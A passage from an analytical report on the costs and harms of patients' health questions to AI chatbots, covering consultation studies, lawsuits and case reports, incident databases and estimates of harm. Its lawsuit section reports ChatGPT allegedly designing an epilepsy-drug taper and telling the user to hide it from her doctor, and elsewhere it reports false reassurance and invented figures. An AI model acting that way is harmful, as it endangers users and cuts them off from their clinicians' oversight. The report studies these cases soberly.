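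A shorter visit can leave the patient worse off. *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent* reports a randomised study of 86 patients awaiting a CT scan. Half of them first got their information from a chatbot that based its answers on documents it looked up. Their median conversation with the doctor then took 120 seconds, compared with 195 for the other patients. Both groups found the information equally clear, but patients who used the chatbot gave it 6.5 out of 10 for easing their worries, while the others gave the doctor 8.3. Some patients may phone later about those worries, and timing only the consultation would miss those calls.

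Chatbots can also increase the number of questions patients ask. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, patients discussed an operation with a doctor before giving consent, and some could put questions to a chatbot under the doctor's supervision. The group without a chatbot asked 20 questions in all, the group with ordinary ChatGPT asked 39, and the group whose chatbot used retrieval asked 52. Each group had only about a dozen patients, and the increase with ordinary ChatGPT could be due to chance. ChatGPT's answers averaged 283 words, three times as long as those from the retrieval version, so a doctor who had to check them would have had much more to read.

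All three studies tested chatbots that clinicians had chosen or supervised, on a subject fixed in advance, so they don't show how long it takes to correct a false belief that a patient got from a public chatbot. To find out, researchers could record ordinary visits, ask patients beforehand what they had looked up, and time the discussion of each false belief. They would then have to subtract the time that similar patients who hadn't used a chatbot spend discussing the same worry.

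### Tests, messages and extra visits

Even a cautious chatbot may lead to more testing. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) argues that developers train chatbots to be wary of recommending medicines, so patients may arrive with advice that favours diagnostic tests over drugs. The researchers worked with a hospital whose patients were mostly rural and had little experience of digital technology. When patients booked an appointment online, on average a day before the visit, the hospital randomly gave some of them a link to a chatbot. Random assignment makes the study well suited to showing whether a chatbot changes the number of tests or prescriptions.

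Counting unneeded tests also requires a rule for deciding which tests were needed. A normal result does not make a test unnecessary, since doctors order many tests to rule out something dangerous. Reviewers would have to judge each order based on what the doctor knew at the time, preferably without knowing whether the patient had used a chatbot.

Messages are easier to count because online patient portals record each one. But the record seldom shows what prompted the message, and a rise in the total could have many causes. Chatbots also reduce clinicians' work. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 14% of recent users had skipped a visit because of AI advice. Some of those visits were probably unnecessary, while others may only have been postponed until the problem was harder to treat. A clinic that counted only the visits chatbots caused would overstate the burden.

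### What prepared patients bring

Some of the time patients spend with a chatbot makes their clinical visit more useful. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) cites earlier research that links good preparation to more accurate diagnosis and better adherence to treatment. The link is a correlation, and patients who prepare may be better organised in other ways.

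The diaries and interviews in *More than Decision Support* (2026) show how preparation can help. One patient with stomach trouble learned from a chatbot to describe the symptoms during flare-ups and the foods that set them off. Another told a doctor about hearing a popping sound. The doctor asked whether the patient was sure, repeated the examination and confirmed the diagnosis. A study that counted every extra minute as burden would have included the time spent on that second examination. Patients' own reports of feeling more confident at appointments also suggest that preparation can help.

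Earlier research is mixed on whether informed patients need longer visits, according to *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication*, the plan for two trials that will time consultations. Informed patients sometimes ask more questions, which adds a little time, but their questions may be more focused.

Doctors disagree about whether patients' use of AI tools is helpful. Of the 393 physicians in *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, 41% agreed that it improves the doctor-patient relationship, 29% disagreed and 30% were neutral. In the American Medical Association's survey, 70% of physicians said that patients' use of general chatbots for health information was positive or made no difference. They were most comfortable with questions about medicines and side effects, which 68% wanted patients to ask a chatbot at least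 sometimes. That comfort may be misplaced, since even an accurate copy of a drug label can mislead.

### Illustration: a clinic with 20 visits a day

The figures in this example are assumptions, apart from the length of a visit. A doctor sees 20 patients a day. In 10% of visits the patient has a false belief that needs correcting, and each correction takes five minutes:

minutes a day = visits × share needing correction × minutes per correction = 20 × 0.10 × 5 = 10

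*Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* gives an average consultation of 14.7 minutes. At that length, the doctor spends 294 minutes a day with patients, and corrections take up 3.4% of that time, or about two-thirds the length of one visit.

| What changes | Range tried | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits needing correction | 2% to 30% | 2 to 30 |
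| Minutes per correction | 2 to 10 | 4 to 20 |

The share of visits involving misinformation matters more than the time each correction takes because it is less certain. The length of the appointment limits how long a correction can take, but a doctor who reports seeing misinformation "a moderate amount" could mean in 2% of visits or 30%. A clinic could easily narrow that range by having its doctors tick a box after each visit in which misinformation came up, for a few weeks.

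Chatbots account for only part of the ten minutes. If they supply one in ten of the false beliefs, and half of those patients would have picked up the same belief elsewhere, chatbots add half a minute a day to this doctor's work. If better preparation shortened one visit by a minute every other day, that would offset the added time. But this estimate leaves out everything that happens after the patient goes home. Half a minute a day comes to about ten minutes a month, so one extra appointment a month would add more work than all the corrections due to chatbots.

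## Finding and recording real cases of harm

Nobody has counted the people whose health has suffered because of a chatbot's answer. The conversations are private, and a patient who got a wrong answer may never suspect it. Having doctors tick a box after each visit can show how often misinformation comes up, but not whether it harmed anyone. The evidence of harm consists of a few individual cases, most of which became public through lawsuits and news stories.

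### Bromide in place of salt

In the best-documented case, a 60-year-old man arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of mental illness and did not mention taking any medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital detained him for psychiatric care.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes how the patient's doctors found the cause of his illness. A blood test showed too much chloride, but his other results suggested that the reading was false. The hospital's test can register bromide as chloride. Bromide poisoning, which can cause psychosis, was common a century ago, when many over-the-counter sedatives contained bromide.

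The man spent three weeks in hospital. As he recovered, he explained that he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

The man's doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. Judging by the dates, they think he used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide. The answer said that context mattered, but it included no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This test shows that ChatGPT could give such an answer, but it doesn't show that the man received one.

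The case report adds that the swap he read about was probably meant for another purpose, such as cleaning. If so, the answer may have been accurate but incomplete. DeVerna and colleagues write that the man was following the chatbot's advice, but his doctors could not establish that. A spokesperson for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, responded to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* by citing the company's terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

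### What a case needs

An assessor needs five kinds of evidence to judge whether a chatbot's answer harmed someone.

| Evidence | Why it matters | In the bromide case |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the exchange | Shows what the person asked and whether the answer was wrong | Missing |
| Timing | The answer must come before the decision | Before the three months of bromide, by the man's account |
| Other sources | The person might have done the same without the chatbot | He had already decided to give up chloride after reading about salt |
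| What the person did | Many people ignore the advice they get | He ate sodium bromide for three months |
| Medical result | The illness may have another cause | His bromide level was over 200 times the top of the normal range, and he recovered after treatment |

The evidence that bromide made the man ill is therefore strong, but the evidence that ChatGPT led him to take it is mostly his own memory. In other cases, the AI's text survives but its effect on the patient's health is uncertain.

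### A year without cancer treatment

Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells that often develops slowly. In August 2024 his oncologist told him it was time to start treatment. Riley became convinced that his leukaemia had turned into a rare, aggressive form and that the recommended drugs would shorten his life. The oncologist found no sign of this in his symptoms, blood tests or scans, according to The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. Riley refused treatment for about a year. By the time he agreed to it, he was too frail for more than a few infusions, and he died in December 2025.

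Part of the text survives because Riley sent his oncologist a report from Perplexity, an AI search engine. His son Ben forwarded the report to two researchers whose work it cited. One of them, David Bond, thought some of its percentages were made up and could not recognise its summary of his own research. Both advised Riley to listen to his oncologist. Checking sources had not protected Riley, who often read the papers that AI tools cited and had far more scientific training than most patients.

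Whether the report changed his decision is less clear. Riley had distrusted the medical system for decades, and he was already hesitating before he told his oncologist about the rare complication. He sent the report in the summer of 2025, after months of refusing, so it may reflect a belief he already held. He also had a history of lung cancer and kidney disease, which makes it harder to tell how much the delay harmed him. In *The role of AI in the death of my father* (2026), his son Ben Riley writes, "I don't think AI killed my father." He thinks his father might well have found other research to justify refusing. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that false information from Perplexity strengthened the refusal and probably prolonged it.

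### Two lawsuits against OpenAI

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026. According to his lawyers' filing, Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), ChatGPT told him that his dizzy spells were not yet serious and that he should rest in a recliner and move little. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, it called this "not something dangerous". Hours later, on 13 July 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. The complaint adds that his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots.

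The complaint quotes the messages, so an assessor can judge some of the answers directly. But Winters's lawyers chose the quotations from a much longer history, and OpenAI could choose others. In October 2024, for example, ChatGPT answered his question about a numb thigh by advising him to consult a healthcare provider. The lawyers allege that such warnings became rarer as the conversations grew longer, but only the full log could confirm this. Winters had also spent years searching online after doctors dismissed his symptoms, and the dizziness might have kept him in his chair even without ChatGPT. But his relatives were urging him to seek care, so he had better advice to follow.

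The second lawsuit concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy and died in 2026. Her parents sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering her anti-seizure drug, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. According to the complaint, as reported in EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), she cut her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 mg to zero. The most serious allegation, reported in *Don't Tell the Doctor* (2026) by the Israeli news site ynet, is that the chatbot told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue even when she had seizures.

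If the full log supports these claims, this case would be stronger evidence of harm than the others, because the instructions were specific and stopping an epilepsy drug is well known to be dangerous. No court has yet examined whether the taper contributed to her death. An assessor would also want to know whether Wan had decided to stop taking the drug before she asked ChatGPT how.

OpenAI replied that newer versions are better at recognising urgent situations. In another case, over a drug overdose, the company told Bloomberg Law that the conversations had taken place on a version that is no longer available (*OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). Both replies may be true, but the doctors in the bromide case tried to put the same question to the model, and outsiders can't do that once a company withdraws it. A saved conversation is then the only evidence of how the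 model answered.

Even when reviewers have the full text, a bad outcome does not prove that the answer was unreasonable. Warren Tierney, an Irishman whose doctors found his cancer late, believes that ChatGPT's reassurance "probably" shortened his life by a few months. But he also told an interviewer that the reassurance was statistically sound, according to Futurism's *License to Kill*. An answer that is right for most people with a symptom can still be wrong for the one who has cancer. A fair reviewer would judge the answer on the information the chatbot had at the time and on whether it explained when to see a doctor.

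### The search for internet harm in 2002

Doctors had similar worries about health websites. For their systematic review in *JAMA*, *Analysis of Cases of Harm Associated With Use of Health Information*, Crocco, Villasis-Keever and Jadad (2002) searched five databases for published cases of harm from online health information. They found 1,512 abstracts and read 186 papers in full, but only three papers described a case. One reported two cases of emotional harm after poor internet searches, and another reported the poisoning of dogs. The third described a cancer patient who had liver and kidney failure after finding misinformation about a medicine online.

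Crocco and colleagues offered three possible explanations: the risk was low, people did not report the cases, or bias affected the results. Some later authors mentioned only the first. *Health-related Information on the Web*, a 2006 paper, cites a systematic review, apparently this one, as finding "a low risk of harm".

Surveys from the period suggest that journals missed many cases. In *Survey of Doctors' Experience of Patients Using the Internet*, also from 2002, 15 of the 191 doctors who gave a definite answer believed that internet use had physically harmed their patients, and five of them called the injury serious. Another 175 were not sure. In a 2010 survey cited in The Health Care Blog's *The Internet's Downsides* (2012), 3% of US adults said that online health advice had harmed them or someone they knew, including 1% who reported serious harm. These are opinions, and several people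 may have been describing the same case. But 1% of US adults was over two million people, so even if nearly all of them were mistaken or describing the same cases, journals had recorded very few of the real ones.

The same surveys suggest that harm was much less common than benefit. About 40% of the doctors who gave a definite answer on benefits had seen patients benefit physically, and 30% of US adults said online information had helped them or someone they knew. The two readings of the 2002 review can therefore both be true. Serious harm was probably uncommon among the many people who looked up health information online, and most of the harm that did occur went unrecorded.

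Published case reports also over-represent some kinds of harm. A case reaches a journal only if the patient mentions the website, the doctor suspects a connection and someone finds it unusual enough to write up. Bromide poisoning meets these conditions because it is rare and develops quickly, and a blood test can confirm it. A man who stops taking his statin and has a heart attack five years later looks like any other heart attack patient, and no doctor could tell whether the tablets would have prevented it. Case reports will therefore miss most of the harm from stopped medicines. Nocebo effects are also hard to find because an ache caused by a frightening answer looks like any other ache.

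Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016) noted in *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* that systematic reviews had still found few documented harms directly attributable to poor online information.

### Are chatbot harms harder to see?

DeVerna and colleagues argue that a chatbot's answer leaves no record outside the company's platform. By contrast, a doctor's advice leaves an entry in the patient's chart, a drug reaction can lead to a report, and a misleading advertisement stays in public view. The chatbot's fluent, confident prose also gives the user no sign of an error. Someone wrongly assured that a symptom is harmless may never connect a later diagnosis with that conversation.

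Their claim about missing records is too strong, since Riley's family and Winters's lawyers both had text to show. A saved chat is in some ways better evidence than a website, because it records the question, the answer and the date, while a web page doesn't show who read it or what they were looking for. But the chat can be hard to get when the patient is confused, has died or has deleted it. A bigger obstacle is that people who don't know they received a wrong answer have no reason to look for it.

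### What databases and regulators record

The AI Incident Database, a public online collection, lists reported harms from AI, mostly drawn from news stories. Its entries can't serve as a count of patients, because its bromide entry has five reports about one man, while *Incident 1281* has two reports about two patients in Hyderabad, India. *Incident 1426* (2026), on Joe Riley, is based only on his son's essay. If an incident has the same causes, harms and AI system as a known one, the database groups it under the first report. This makes the collection easier to read, but a drug-safety officer would want to count those repeats, since they can show that a problem is common.

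Details of reported cases can also be unreliable. One of the Hyderabad patients reportedly lost her transplanted kidney after ChatGPT told her that a normal blood test meant she could stop her medicines. In the press account reproduced in the AI Incident Database, she stopped her "antibiotics" in one sentence and all her medication in the next. The difference matters because the drugs that transplant patients need to prevent rejection are not antibiotics.

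The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to label news stories. One entry, *AI Chatbots Spread Dangerous Medical Misinformation*, is based on news coverage of two studies. The monitor classes it as an incident with actual harm, although the entry identifies no injured patient. A count that included such entries would mix potential harm with harm that occurred.

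Drug regulators have better systems, but these are designed to track medical products. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, publishes the reports it receives about such products. DeVerna and colleagues point out that no equivalent rules cover chatbots' health answers. If someone has a seizure after stopping lamotrigine on a chatbot's advice, a regulator might receive a report about the drug, but it would include the chatbot only if the person filling in the form knew about the conversation and thought to mention it.

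An international project previously set up the Database of Adverse Events Related to the Internet to collect reports of harm from online health information, according to the 2003 paper *Reasons for Consulting a Doctor on the Internet*.

### Proposals for better records

DeVerna and colleagues propose giving users a right to retrieve their health conversations so they can show them to a doctor. This would have helped in the bromide case once the man was lucid. It is also the proposal that intrudes least on privacy, provided the patient decides who sees the text. For patients who die or lose capacity, the law would have to specify whether relatives may request the conversations.

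They also want reports of harmful exchanges to go into a shared system, where investigators could look for patterns as they do with drug reactions. Companies would contribute the exchanges that their own systems flag. A useful report would need to include the model version, the full conversation and the medical result. Investigators could then discover that a chatbot keeps giving the same dangerous advice about one drug, and the company could correct it for every user.

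Like reports of side effects, these reports could not show how often harm occurs. According to Inspire's *Can Patient-Generated Health Communication on the Internet Enhance Pharmacovigilance?*, clinicians report too few drug reactions because they lack time, fear legal consequences or doubt the cause. All of these reasons would also apply to reporting harm from chatbots. Publicity can increase the number of reports, as it did in New Zealand's medicine scares. A widely reported lawsuit might double the reports about ChatGPT in a month without any change in its answers.

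Company reports have another bias. DeVerna and colleagues point out that a company reporting on itself decides what counts as harm and has little reason to publish cases against its own interest. A company that searches its logs thoroughly would also appear more dangerous than one that barely searches them. For these reasons, DeVerna and colleagues want independent researchers to have continuing access to the systems people use, in every language those systems support.

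The privacy objection is strongest here, because health conversations contain symptoms, diagnoses and personal details, and removing a name may not hide someone with a rare disease in a small town. In a survey that DeVerna and colleagues cite, 36% of people who used AI for health advice said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Some would stop asking if they thought researchers might read their questions. DeVerna and colleagues accept that any rule must specify who gets access, to what, and with what protections. They also warn that a legal right to access may achieve little, because very large online platforms have given researchers much less access than EU law already requires.

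Researchers could start with volunteers, without waiting for new laws. They could ask several thousand people on long-term medicines to share their future chatbot conversations and pharmacy records, then check whether those who received wrong answers about a drug were more likely to miss the next refill. Volunteers may be more careful than most people, and knowing that researchers will read their questions could change what they ask. But the study would include people who never suspected an error, and record how many wrong answers led to no change.

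## Estimating the scale of harm from chatbot errors

The recorded cases show that a chatbot's answer can contribute to serious harm, but not how often this happens. Until researchers follow a large group of users, anyone who needs an estimate has to multiply figures from different studies, several of which weren't about chatbots.

### The formula

gross harm = people asking × share of answers that are unsafe × added chance of acting × harm per action

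net harm = gross harm − harm the same people would have come to without the chatbot

This shortens the earlier chain from answer to harm by combining belief and reaction in one term, because studies of what patients do measure both at once. The "added" chance excludes people who would have acted anyway. If 8 in 100 people would stop a medicine without the wrong answer, and 10 in 100 stop after seeing it, the added chance is 2 in 100.

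The second line accounts for the sources people might have used instead. If the chatbot prevents more harm than it causes, the net harm is negative.

### Illustration: Americans who ask about side effects

The table illustrates the first line of the formula by applying it to people who stop a medicine after asking a chatbot about its side effects. It is not a forecast.

| Step | Figure used | Result |
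|---|---|---|
| US adults who have used AI for health | West Health and Gallup survey | 66 million |
| Those who asked about side effects | 46% | 30 million |
| Those who got an unsafe answer | 5% to 13% | 1.5 to 4 million |
| Extra people who stopped a medicine | 0.8 percentage points | 12,000 to 32,000 |
| Serious events among them over ten years | 1% to 2.9% | 120 to 930 |

The 5% to 13% range comes from the HealthAdvice test of four chatbots. Draelos and colleagues made a similar estimate by applying their lowest rate to the 43 million US patients who ask chatbots medical questions each month, which gave more than two million unsafe answers a month. Their estimate does not account for whether anyone acts on the answers. The next step in the table removes more than 99% of the people who received an unsafe answer.

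That step borrows from the British statin scare, in which 8.1% of prescriptions lapsed among people without cardiovascular disease and Matthews and colleagues found 11% higher odds of stopping after the coverage. Odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening, so:

odds before = 0.081 ÷ 0.919 = 0.088

odds after = 0.088 × 1.11 = 0.098

chance after = 0.098 ÷ 1.098 = 8.9%

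The difference is 0.8 percentage points. For people who already had cardiovascular disease, the same calculation gives 0.7 points. The final step uses the same study's estimate of how many heart attacks, strokes and similar events would follow for each extra person who stopped.

### Where the borrowed numbers may not fit

The 46% is a share of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, while the 66 million is everyone who said they had used it for health at all. The 18% of all adults in West Health-Gallup's table, about 48 million people, avoids that mismatch but covers every kind of AI tool. West Health-Gallup's *Types of AI tools used for health-related information (last 30 days)* shows that only 61% of recent users had used a general chatbot, while 17% had used a wearable device such as a smartwatch. Since 61% of 48 million is 29 million, 30 million is a fair figure for chatbots.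 It is still too high for this purpose, because some of those people were asking about a medicine they had not started or one a relative takes.

The unsafe rate is harder to defend. An answer that wrongly plays down a risk is unsafe but won't make anyone stop a medicine. Most reviewers would rate an accurate copy of a product label safe, even though it might lead someone to stop.

Two other studies of real conversations produced very different rates. The lower rate comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the trial, 2,302 adults each talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career, relationships or hobbies. A filter checked every reply and replaced harmful ones before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 people (0.96%) would have received at least one potentially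 harmful reply.

The higher rate comes from *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026). The researchers paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories, which contained 15,555 health conversations. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 7 for safety, and a conversation counted as high-risk if its worst answer scored 3 or less. Between 20.6% and 26.3% of conversations were high-risk, depending on the country.

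Much of this gap comes from what each team counted. The British figure includes chats about careers and hobbies, and counts only replies that the filter flagged and people then judged potentially harmful. The four-country figure covers only health, rates each conversation by its worst moment, and includes answers rated only "somewhat unsafe". It also varies with the type of question. Between 8% and 12% of conversations about general health information were high-risk, compared with 40% to 48% of those about managing a condition. A question about side effects could belong to either group.

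The added chance of stopping is the least reliable number in the table. The 0.8 points apply to each prescription that ran out, and a patient may have several in six months. Matthews and colleagues studied roughly 690,000 patients in a database covering about 7% of the UK, which suggests around 10 million statin users nationally. The roughly 219,000 extra people who stopped are about 2% of those users. Using 2% in the illustration would raise the result to between 30,000 and 80,000 people.

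The British figure is also an average over everyone taking a statin, including people who never saw the coverage. If only a quarter of patients saw it, and only they reacted, the effect on them was four times the average. But the coverage went on for months and also reached doctors, while a chatbot user may get one answer and forget it.

People seem willing to act on a chatbot's advice. Two to three weeks after the British trial, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 73% of those who had discussed health. Even when the advice had serious consequences or was hard to reverse, more than 60% said they had followed it. But 59.5% of the people who had only chatted about hobbies also said they had followed advice, so these figures probably overstate how often people act on it. The filter had also removed harmful replies, and following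 a suggestion about exercise is very different from stopping a heart medicine.

In the survey of Australians who had watched *Catalyst*, about 23% said they had stopped their cholesterol medicine, at least for a time. This is the closest evidence on how often people stop a drug after a direct message against it. Some of them would have stopped anyway, so 23 percentage points is a high upper value for the added chance of stopping. The lower end of the British study's plausible range gives about 0.4 points.

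The harm from stopping a medicine depends on the medicine. The 1% to 2.9% range applies to British statin users, many of whom were at moderate risk. Trials suggest that five years on an effective statin dose prevents a major vascular event in about 10% of people who already have vascular disease. Stopping an epilepsy drug can be fatal within days, while stopping a hay fever tablet may lead to a week of sneezing. Nobody knows the average harm across all the medicines people ask chatbots about.

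### Which uncertainty matters most

If 30 million people ask, 9% of them get unsafe answers, those answers raise the share who stop by 0.8 percentage points, and 2% of the additional people who stop are seriously harmed, the formula gives about 430 serious events over ten years. In the table, one number changes at a time while the others stay fixed.

| Number changed | Range tried | Serious events over ten years | Highest ÷ lowest |
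|---|---|---|---|
| People asking | 30 to 48 million | 430 to 690 | 1.6 |
| Share of answers unsafe | 1% to 26% | 50 to 1,250 | 26 |
| Added chance of stopping | 0.4 to 23 points | 220 to 12,400 | 58 |
| Harm per stop | 1% to 10% | 220 to 2,200 | 10 |

The added chance of stopping is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate. Better surveys of how many people use chatbots would hardly change the result, and even with perfectly measured error rates, this one term would leave a 58-fold range.

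The estimate ranges from 12 events, with all four numbers at their lowest values, to nearly 290,000, with all four at their highest. Neither extreme is likely, because all four numbers would have to be wrong in the same direction. The highest figure would also require 2.9 million extra people to stop a medicine after one month's questions, and a change that large would probably show up in pharmacy records. A range from a few dozen to several thousand events is more plausible.

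These figures cover the people who ask in a single month. Multiplying them by 12 would overstate a year's harm, because many of the same people ask again and those who had already stopped a medicine would be counted more than once. The estimate also leaves out nocebo symptoms and clinicians' time. Both may affect far more people than stopping does, since a worried patient can develop symptoms or ring the surgery while still taking the medicine.

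### A second route: skipped visits

Another way to estimate harm is to start from what people say they have done, which avoids guessing how likely they are to act on AI advice. In the same survey, West Health-Gallup asked recent users whether, in the past 30 days, they "did not go see a healthcare provider you otherwise would have seen" because of information or advice from AI. Fourteen percent said yes. The wording is meant to exclude visits people would not have made anyway, though respondents can only guess which those were.

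Raynes and Maese project the 14% to about 14 million adults, but 14% of the 66 million people who have used AI for health is only about 9 million. Reaching 14 million would require about 100 million recent users, or 38% of adults. The side-effect figures imply a similar share, about four adults in ten, so Gallup very probably based the projection on everyone who had asked an AI tool about any of its listed topics that month.

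The figure for chatbots alone should be lower. If people who used a general chatbot skipped visits as often as other recent users, about 8.5 million of them skipped one (61% of the 14 million). Other polls also suggest that 14 million is too high for chatbots. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 15% of adults ever use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor, and KFF found that 16% had used AI for this in the past year. Either share is about 40 million people, so more than a third of them would have had to decide against a visit in a single month to reach 14 million.

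Skipping a visit does not always cause harm. Many complaints clear up without treatment, and a chatbot that correctly tells someone a cold needs no appointment saves that person money and frees a slot for someone else. According to West Health, 84% of recent users still saw a provider, so some of those who skipped one visit probably made another later.

If 5% to 13% of the 8.5 million acted on unsafe advice, that would be roughly 430,000 to 1.1 million people a month. If one in 1,000 of them came to serious harm, the monthly total would be 430 to 1,100 people. If one in 100 did, it would be 4,300 to 11,000. Nobody has measured the proportion who come to serious harm, so the second method, like the first, depends on a poorly known number.

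The unsafe rate may also differ for answers that persuade people to stay at home. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read 128 of the high-risk conversations closely, and in 56 of them ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down how serious or urgent the problem was. False reassurance is a common fault, and people who skipped a visit may have received more of it than average. But people also use their own judgement, and someone with crushing chest pain is less likely to be talked out of seeking care.

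A Canadian Medical Association survey asked about harm more directly. Global News reports that people who followed health advice from AI were five times as likely as those who didn't to say it had led to an adverse reaction or a negative effect on their health. We can't estimate the number of patients harmed from this ratio without knowing how common the problem was in either group. The comparison is also hard to interpret, because people who don't follow advice are unlikely to be harmed by it, and people who are already ill may both ask AI more often and feel worse.

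### The case for a small or negative net harm

Few people would have gone without information if chatbots did not exist. In KFF's poll, 68% of adults had used a search engine to look for health information in the past year and 80% had asked a professional. Similar shares had used social media and AI. When YouGov asked Americans where they go first, 8% named AI tools, 12% friends or family, 5% social media and 2% online forums.

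If people would act on either source equally readily, the net harm depends on the difference between two error rates:

net share of unsafe answers = chatbot's share − share from the source people would have used

Suppose the chatbot's share of unsafe advice is 9%, as in the middle case above. If the alternative would have given unsafe advice 7% of the time, the net share is 2%, and the 430 events become about 95. If the alternative's share is 12%, the chatbot prevents about 145 events. A modest change in the alternative's share, which nobody has measured for side effects, can therefore change the estimate from net harm to net benefit.

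In the best direct comparison, a randomised trial led from Oxford, people using a chatbot chose what to do about everyday symptoms no better or worse than people using their usual sources. This suggests that chatbots cause close to zero net harm to decisions about where to seek care. Going without a chatbot is also becoming less different from using one, because many people who gave up chatbots would still read the AI summaries above their search results.

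KFF found that 19% of people who used AI for health did so largely because they could not afford a provider, and 18% because they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. For these people, even a mediocre answer may be better than none. In the NOHARM test of specialist referrals, Wu and colleagues found that the worst system's advice was less dangerous than doing nothing.

However, that comparison should not be applied to side effects. NOHARM's patients had problems that a doctor thought needed a specialist, so inaction was dangerous. A person who gets no answer about a side effect will usually keep taking the medicine, which is the safer course for most long-term medicines. Chatbot answers can therefore help people with untreated symptoms and still harm people who were content with their tablets.

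### The case for a large one

The illustration counts one answer per person, but many people ask often. Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024* reports a survey of 8,000 US adults in which 64% of AI users asked health questions at least weekly. If someone asks four questions a month and each answer has a 5% to 13% chance of being unsafe, they have a 19% to 43% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer that month.

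That sum holds only if errors are independent, which they probably aren't. In the four-country study, users with any health conversations had an average of about 21. If each conversation had carried the same one-in-five risk, and everyone had a similar number, nearly every user would have had a high-risk one, but only 52% to 62% did. Either a few heavy users had most of the conversations or the risk was concentrated in certain people. In both cases, fewer people would be exposed, but some would be exposed repeatedly.

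Error rates from single questions may also leave out dangers that depend on who is asking. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had the model score 5,657 of the conversations a second time, with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier ones, such as an ulcer or a past operation. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe became high-risk. Fitness advice changed the most. The size of the increase is doubtful, because a model given a list of someone's weaknesses may be inclined to find danger. But a doctor reading one anonymous question, as in HealthAdvice, can't see this kind of risk.

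Users' doubts help keep the added chance of acting low, but they offer little protection against omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM.

Chatbot errors can also harm people without access to care, because they have nobody to correct a bad answer. The person harmed may not be the user. In one donated conversation, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease.

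Better models may not solve the problem as quickly as their test scores suggest. In the donated conversations, the high-risk share rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and fell with GPT-5.2 only in India and Nigeria. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may refuse less and hold longer conversations. They can't fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of the period in which people used it, and users may have brought more serious problems to the chatbot as they came to trust it.

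On balance, the evidence suggests a small net effect for people deciding whether to seek care and a modest net harm for people asking about medicines they already take. The second judgement is less certain because it rests mainly on the fact that continuing a medicine is usually safe, and a few badly handled questions about drugs such as anticoagulants or epilepsy medicines could outweigh thousands about statins.

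### Data that would narrow the range

Since the added chance of stopping causes most of the uncertainty, measuring it should come first. Linking volunteers' chatbot conversations to their pharmacy records would do this, but the number of volunteers needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Suppose that 9% of people asking about a medicine they take get an unsafe answer, and that 8.1% of the others stop. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the study would need:

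| Extra stopping after an unsafe answer | Volunteers needed |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | About 3,700 |
| 0.8 percentage points | About 116,000 |

A study of a few thousand people could therefore rule out the high end of the range, but it could not confirm the British figure. Because the study would not be randomised, the researchers would have to account for the possibility that people who ask leading questions are already inclined to stop.

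The four-country project shows that researchers can collect the conversations without help from the companies. A program on each participant's computer removed names and email addresses before the upload, and the team has published its safety ratings for others to check. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella propose having participants donate conversations in this way as a prototype for monitoring chatbots after release, as regulators monitor medicines. Adding pharmacy and hospital records would let researchers measure outcomes as well as risk.

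Comparing chatbots with other sources requires a separate test. Physicians could rate answers to the same side-effect questions from a chatbot, the top search results and a pharmacist, without knowing which source gave each answer. The test should also include answers from physicians, since their error rate is unknown.

Three months after people report skipping a visit, a survey company could ask them what the problem had been, whether it had cleared up and whether they had needed urgent care. With their permission, a doctor could then check their records and judge whether skipping the visit had mattered. A few hundred such interviews would replace the guess of one in 100 or one in 1,000 with an estimate.

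## Making chatbot answers safer

Developers can start reducing harm without knowing its exact scale. Gross harm is calculated by multiplying several factors, so halving either the share of unsafe answers or the added chance that someone acts on one halves the harm. Developers can reduce errors by having models look up sources, giving them better instructions and having them check one another, while disclaimers are meant to change what users do. Most studies have measured only errors, so it is often unclear whether better answers lead patients to act more safely.

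### Answers based on medical sources

Retrieval means having a model look up documents and base its answer on them. The four clinical tools that Wu and colleagues included in NOHARM all work this way and had lower rates of potentially severe harm than any other system.

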